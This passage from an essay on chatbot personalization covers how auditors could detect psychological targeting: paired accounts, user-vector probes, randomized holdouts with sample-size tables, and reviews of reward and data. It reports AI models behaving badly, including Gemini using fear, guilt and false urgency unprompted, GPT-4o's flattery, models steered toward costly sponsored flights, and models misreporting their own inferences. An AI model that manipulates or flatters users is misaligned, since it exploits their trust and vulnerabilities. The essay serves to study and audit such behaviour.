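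Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't specify which restrictions belong in which tier, and that they assume companies will act in good faith or regulators will make them. They note that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an open model without any tiers.

### Letting people see and change their profiles

Gârbacea would let people view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and would prioritize what they state directly over what the system infers. PRISM-X participants likewise preferred methods that rely on what people deliberately tell a chatbot. These controls require a profile that people can read instead of an opaque vector. For example, PReF's labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", could become sliders.

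A readable profile is also easier to misuse than a vector. An advertiser needs trait data to decode a vector, but can act immediately on a line such as "wants reassurance when worried". Changing a slider may not change the advertising system's own records. People also have to know that the controls exist. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) point out in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* that Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button gives only superficial information, and only to users who ask for it.

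One study tested whether people could learn to recognize targeting without the platform's help. British women aged 18 to 40 looked at the ten beauty advertisements from the Facebook experiment by Matz and colleagues, and judged whether each was aimed at someone with their personality. In the first experiment, with 284 participants, one group first answered eight questions about extraversion and saw how they compared with other people. This group got 90% right, compared with 64% for a group that had answered questions about technology.

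The second experiment, with 544 participants, tested the parts of the training separately and found that getting people to think about how extraverted they were helped, but explaining the trait did not. Accuracy was 83% after the questionnaire without feedback, 72% after a description of extraversion, and 70% after an unrelated description.

This task was easier than noticing targeting in a chatbot. Participants knew there was something to detect and saw advertisements of both kinds, while a chatbot user normally sees one reply and not the versions other users get. The training also covers only one trait at a time. A platform that ran the training would obtain the personality scores that targeting needs, which is a good reason to use the independent websites or printed flyers that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest.

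They did not measure whether recognizing an advertisement makes it less persuasive. The experiments with pop-up warnings in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* suggest that knowing about the targeting offers little protection. On a five-point scale of self-reported persuasiveness, matched advertisements scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than the others, and the warning lowered their scores by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. Some participants may have read the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

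The researchers concluded that the warning had no practical effect, but they counted any effect under 0.126 points as negligible, and that is more than half of the targeting advantage in every experiment. A modest benefit is therefore still possible. They suggest testing warnings together with the recognition training.

### Should anyone build these models?

The surest safeguard is not to learn individual preferences at all. Gârbacea describes the objection to building models of these preferences as a concern that a system that learns people's psychology gains the power to exploit it, so the danger lies in the design, however carefully a company runs it. Gârbacea replies that using one model for everyone also imposes on people, because pooled training favors the majority's taste and the raters are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. The paper calls this manipulation through homogenization.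 It describes the risks of personalization as manageable and the harms of refusing it as "certain and ongoing".

A chatbot that answers a user more gently than he would like isn't manipulating him, because it neither deceives him nor exploits a weakness, and he can ask it to be blunt. But the concern behind the complaint about manipulation is fair. Pooled models do serve minorities worse, and avoiding personalization doesn't prevent flattery, since the GPT-4o update became too flattering even though it was trained on shared ratings.

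The drawbacks of refusing are much less certain than Gârbacea suggests. The paper cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. But when real people rated their conversations in PRISM-X, user vectors improved very little on pooled training. This average result could hide larger gains for minorities, though current reward models do badly on people with unusual tastes.

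The objection also goes beyond the evidence so far, which shows only a small persuasive gain from personal information. The objection is more convincing when applied to a company that has years of data on its users and can run randomized tests on them. Gârbacea tests none of the safeguards meant to manage that risk, and most of them do little to restrain a company that keeps the raw data.

For now, a chatbot could let people state how they want it to answer and keep those settings where they can read and erase them, instead of fitting a hidden vector to their reactions. This would address much of the complaint that chatbots favor majority taste, while losing very little measured benefit. It would work less well for people who can't describe what they want. If learned vectors become much better at serving those people, the vectors will also become more valuable to anyone who wants to reuse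 them.

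## How could an auditor detect psychological targeting?

An auditor can't tell from a single conversation whether a chatbot tailors its persuasion to the user, and needs something to compare that conversation with. The four audits below draw their comparisons from the chatbot's replies, the profile it keeps, its users' behavior and the company's training records.

### Paired test accounts

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot sells travel insurance differently to anxious people. The auditor opens two accounts with the same age, location and subscription, and runs 20 scripted conversations on each. The scripts match except that one user worries a lot and the other doesn't. Both users then ask whether they need insurance for a week in Spain. Coders record each reply's factual claims, its pressure (urgency, fear, repeated offers) and its recommendation, without knowing which account received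 it.

A gentler tone for the worrier is ordinary personalization. The chatbot goes beyond that if it tells the worrier that one traveler in ten loses a bag but tells the calm user it's one in a hundred, or if it steers only the worrier to the expensive policy.

Chatbots can answer identical accounts differently, so the auditor also has to measure how much those answers vary. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, ran two accounts with the same name, age and behavior in every condition for this reason. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the advertisements that outside tools return to AI agents vary when a query is repeated. The two sets of advertisements had an overlap of 0.94, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the intent changed, for example from a general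 question to wanting to buy.

Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of advertisements in a working chatbot. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes how Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 ChatGPT accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements. The odds of getting an advertisement fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, or about 18% for an extra $10,000. Race made no significant difference, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The researchers couldn't say why poorer accounts saw more advertisements. They studied who saw advertisements, not whether the wording fitted anyone's psychology, and no published chatbot audit seems to have varied the accounts' personality traits.

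Comparing paired accounts takes relatively few replies. If 10% of replies to calm users and 15% of replies to worriers contain a frightening claim, about 680 replies per group give a good chance of detecting the difference. The auditor should spread these replies over many accounts, because replies to one account share the same history.

However, the method's result can depend on how the auditor signals the trait. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, a 2026 study, compared several ways of telling a model about a user. In one set of questions, the gap between users aged 35 to 54 and those aged 55 and over was significant both when users stated their age and when the model saw past conversations, but in opposite directions.

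The wording of the test question also affects the result. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment in which most of 23 models, after a soft nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The most effective countermeasure a user could type, a request for a comparison table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero for two OpenAI models. An auditor who happened to make the same request might conclude that a steered chatbot was honest.

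### Can software recognize a targeted message?

A simpler method would be a program that reads a message and warns the user if it was written for people like them. Simchon and colleagues built a prototype in 2023. Their first model, described earlier, predicted Reddit users' personalities from what they wrote. They applied it to 10,050 other users, then trained a second model to predict those estimated personalities from a story each user had read and commented on favorably. They assumed that text that appeals to neurotic readers, for example, would have a recognizable style.

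The second model's predictions had an average correlation of .13 with the estimated personalities. For 939 people who had taken a real questionnaire, the average was .05, which would correctly place about 52 people in 100 in the upper or lower half on a trait. Only the correlations for neuroticism (.11) and openness (.10) were statistically significant.

The model did better at sorting messages. Simchon and colleagues ran it on more than 1,500 British political advertisements from Facebook and picked 20 with very high openness scores and 20 with very low ones. Fifty independent raters also judged the first group to be more open in character. This is encouraging, but the test covered only extreme cases, and the raters judged the advertisements' character, not whether open people found them persuasive.

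The researchers suggest a browser extension that gradually learns a user's personality and warns them when a political advertisement seems to match it. Such a tool would raise a lot of false alarms. If 10 messages in 1,000 were targeted, and the tool caught 8 of them but also flagged 10% of the rest, 99 of its 107 warnings would be wrong. More fundamentally, a match isn't evidence of targeting. An arts festival may use the same adventurous language for everyone, and only a comparison with what other people saw would reveal that.

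### Examining the user vector

An auditor with access to the company's systems can test whether the user vector predicts a psychological trait. The auditor gives consenting users a questionnaire on personality, and perhaps on gambling, debt or depression, then uses some of those users to fit a model that predicts the trait from the vector, and tests the model on the rest. If the true correlation between predicted and measured traits is .22, the level Perla and colleagues found for digital footprints, an auditor with a test group of about 160 people has an 80% chance of detecting it. For a correlation of .10, the auditor needs about 780.

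A vector can contain a trait that the chatbot never acts on, so the auditor also has to change the vector and check whether the answers change. The auditor keeps the question and conversation the same, and compares the system's answer using the user's own vector with its answer using an average one. A more specific test is to move the vector only along the direction that predicts neuroticism, but this can produce a vector that no real person has, and the chatbot may behave oddly for that reason alone.

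Researchers have developed similar tests for profiles that a chatbot stores as text. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether a model can identify a user's preference and whether its replies follow that preference. Without memory of the users, each of the four models tested correctly answered fewer than 3% of 1,000 questions about those users, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model got it from memory. *ConMem* (2026) compares a reply written with a particular memory to one written without it. A judge labels the change as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky (unsupported, overgeneralized or invasive). For an audit of targeting, I would add a label for increased pressure on the user, since a reply can use an accurate memory to frighten someone.

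Asking a chatbot what it has inferred about a user is an unreliable way to detect targeting. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about a person, had them write something personalized, then asked them to label their own claims as grounded, inferred, stereotyped or fabricated. The paper warns that this self-monitoring is misleading.

Outside auditors can rarely inspect user profiles directly. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) notes that companies typically keep them locked in their own systems. Users can give auditors the data they can see, and *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) includes a survey that guides people through copying out ChatGPT's memory of them. An auditor could load those memories into test accounts, which would be more realistic than scripted ones. A profile stored as a learned vector doesn't appear on any settings page, but an outsider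 might infer part of a hidden profile from an agent's choices, as UMPeek did.

Even with full access, this audit finds only the traits someone thought to measure. It also misses anything the chatbot infers from the current conversation, and it can't show whether the changed replies influence anyone.

### A randomized holdout

To measure influence, the company has to randomly assign some users to a generic model and leave the rest with the personalized one. Everything else stays the same, including prices and the available advertisements. After a few months, the auditor compares what the two groups bought, how much they spent, what they believe and how often they came back. The auditor counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who stopped using the chatbot, because the assigned model may have caused them to quit.

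About a month after a purchase or a big decision, the auditor asks people in both groups whether they would make it again, and counts refunds and cancellations. If personalization raises sales without raising regret, it may just be helping people find what they want, but if both rise, that looks much more like manipulation. The auditor should compare regretted purchases per user, not per purchase, because personalization also changes who buys.

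A holdout measures what personalization adds, so it would miss manipulation that the generic model also produces. The flattering GPT-4o update would have passed a holdout test if both groups had received it. Adding a third group that gets no sales messages would help detect this shared manipulation. Regret is also an imperfect measure, because people who have been thoroughly persuaded may be glad they were.

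### How many people does a holdout need?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at 5% significance. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For an average on a scale, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · SD² / d²

SD is the standard deviation of people's answers, and d is the difference to detect. Personal information added 0.43 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. With a standard deviation of 20, detecting that difference would take about 34,000 people per group. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula uses p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) in place of 2 · SD².

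| Outcome | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, SD of 20 | 0.43 points | 34,000 |
| Opinion, adjusted for each person's starting view (SD of 15) | 0.43 points | 19,000 |
| Clicks | 0.30% to 0.33% | 550,000 |
| Clicks | 1.30% to 1.43% | 125,000 |
| Purchases | 10 to 15 per 100,000 | 785,000 |

The fourth row uses a click rate from ChatGPT. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that the marketing firm SE Ranking ran its own advertisements there for two weeks and got 1,263 clicks from more than 97,000 views, or about 1.3%, and very few sign-ups. If SE Ranking had split those views between a matched and a generic advertisement, it could have reliably detected only a relative increase in click rate of about 16% or more, even if every view came from a different person.

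A university could barely afford the opinion study. It couldn't recruit the more than one million people needed to detect a slightly higher click rate, and a study of purchases would need even more. Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample. With 1,000 people per group, a university could reliably detect only shifts of 2.5 points or more, so a null result would be almost no evidence against an effect of 0.43 points.

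These numbers are small for a large chatbot company. It doesn't have to split its users equally. With 5% of participants in the holdout, the opinion study needs about 18,000 people on the generic model and 340,000 on the personalized one. The company could also measure clicks and purchases from its ordinary records, without paying anyone to take part.

### When averages hide harm

Even a huge holdout can miss serious harm to a small share of users. Suppose personalization moves 2% of users by 5 points and has no effect on the rest. (In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot learned to single out a minority of that size.) The average effect is then 0.1 points, and detecting it would take about 630,000 people per group.

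If the auditor already knows who is at risk, perhaps from a questionnaire about gambling, about 250 of those people per group are enough. Finding them means screening about 25,000 users. Searching for the vulnerable group afterwards is less reliable, because testing 50 subgroups would produce two or three significant differences by chance. A standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 550 people per group in the subgroup that matters. The auditor should therefore name the groups in advance, using what is known about vulnerabilities such as gambling, debt and bereavement.

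Auditors can also track what individual people receive, which can reveal patterns that an average hides. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) collected the advertisements shown to a panel of users over three months. Older participants were more likely to see deceptive advertisements and clickbait, and Black participants were more likely to see clickbait. The study separately examined advertisements that advertisers had not targeted, which helps distinguish the platform's role in these patterns from the advertisers'. A panel of chatbot users could similarly donate their conversations, though these would be far more private than a list of advertisements.

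### What have developers and governments tested?

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) is the most detailed evaluation of manipulation that a developer has published. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them toward one side. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A control group read one-sided information cards.

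The researchers counted eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version that wasn't, so the model sometimes used these tactics without being asked.

Using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably make the model more persuasive. On policy, the versions with and without manipulative instructions both changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the version told to manipulate did better on one of four outcomes. The model had the least effect on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging other groups with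 more, but these correlations were exploratory and weren't corrected for multiple tests.

An auditor who compares paired accounts by counting frightening phrases is measuring how the chatbot treats people. That treatment may be objectionable in itself, but the count is a poor guide to how much the chatbot influences them. Results from one country or subject also don't generalize well to others. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States.

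The behavioral outcomes were more realistic than a rating, since participants believed they were giving up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try a supplement. But Akbulut and colleagues didn't give the model any personal profiles, and they leave highly personalized manipulation to future work. Among studies with government involvement, the best test of personal information is still Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, whose lead author worked at Britain's AI Security Institute. That study tested single conversations about politics, which can't replace a holdout on a real product.

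### Following the reward and the data

In the fourth audit, the auditor examines what the company trained its chatbot to do. The auditor lists every term in the reward and traces each one to a recorded event, such as a thumbs-up, a click, a purchase or a change in an opinion survey. A term's name can be misleading, since a score called "user value" might include clicks on sponsored links. To see whether a suspicious term matters, the auditor can set its weight to zero, rescore the same candidate replies and check whether different ones score highest.

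An auditor should examine the reward and also the criteria for releasing a model and for choosing the winner of a trial. If a company builds ten versions of a chatbot without using sales data and then releases the one that sells the most, sales have still shaped the product. The auditor should also trace the user vector and chat records to every system that reads them.

An auditor can learn part of what ad selection is optimized for from public documents. OpenAI tells advertisers that its system selects advertisements by "expected relevance and outcomes", and that they can have a campaign optimized for clicks or for conversions such as purchases, so user behavior is an explicit goal of ad selection. OpenAI says advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's replies, but its page for advertisers doesn't explain what is used to train those replies.

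Outsiders can check that promise only indirectly. Search Engine Land reports a test in which ChatGPT cited only 3.63% of the companies that advertised next to its answers. That fits the promise, but a better test would compare how often ChatGPT cites a company before and after the company starts buying advertisements. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't rule out subtle changes to the answers without access to the training data or fine-tuning.

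An auditor can see some data flows from a browser. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined 20 popular chatbots and found that three sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service. Fifteen shared conversation links or identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. This method can't detect transfers between a company's own servers, which is how a user vector would reach its advertising department.

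A review of one company's records also misses content that its AI receives from outside. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 public servers that offer tools to AI agents. Such advertising is rare, but only 9.3% of the advertisements carried an explicit label, and the agent's model determines whether the user sees it. Records also go out of date. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to OpenAI's advertising rules between March and August. The most basic limit is that a chatbot can learn to manipulate people from thumbs-ups alone, even if nobody designed the reward to encourage manipulation.

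### Who can get access?

| Audit | Access it needs | Who could compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Paired accounts | Ordinary accounts that the company doesn't close | No order needed |
| User vector | The vectors, consenting users' trait scores, and a way to rerun the chatbot with a different vector | EU data protection authorities |
| Randomized holdout | Control over which model live users get, their records, and a later survey | Usually only the company, unless a settlement or new law requires it |
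| Training review | Reward definitions, training data, trial results and records of data transfers | EU data protection and AI authorities, and the US Federal Trade Commission |

Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can order a company to provide information and access to its data and equipment. Ana can also request her own personal data, which should include her vector, but a list of numbers is of little use to her without the model that takes it as input. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, evaluate the models itself. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers get internal data, but only from platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large.

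In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect a particular violation. It did this in September 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots. American researchers have no general right of access like the one in the Digital Services Act.

These powers mostly cover records that already exist. If a company has never run a holdout, a regulator can demand all of the company's files and still not learn whether personalization changed what people did.
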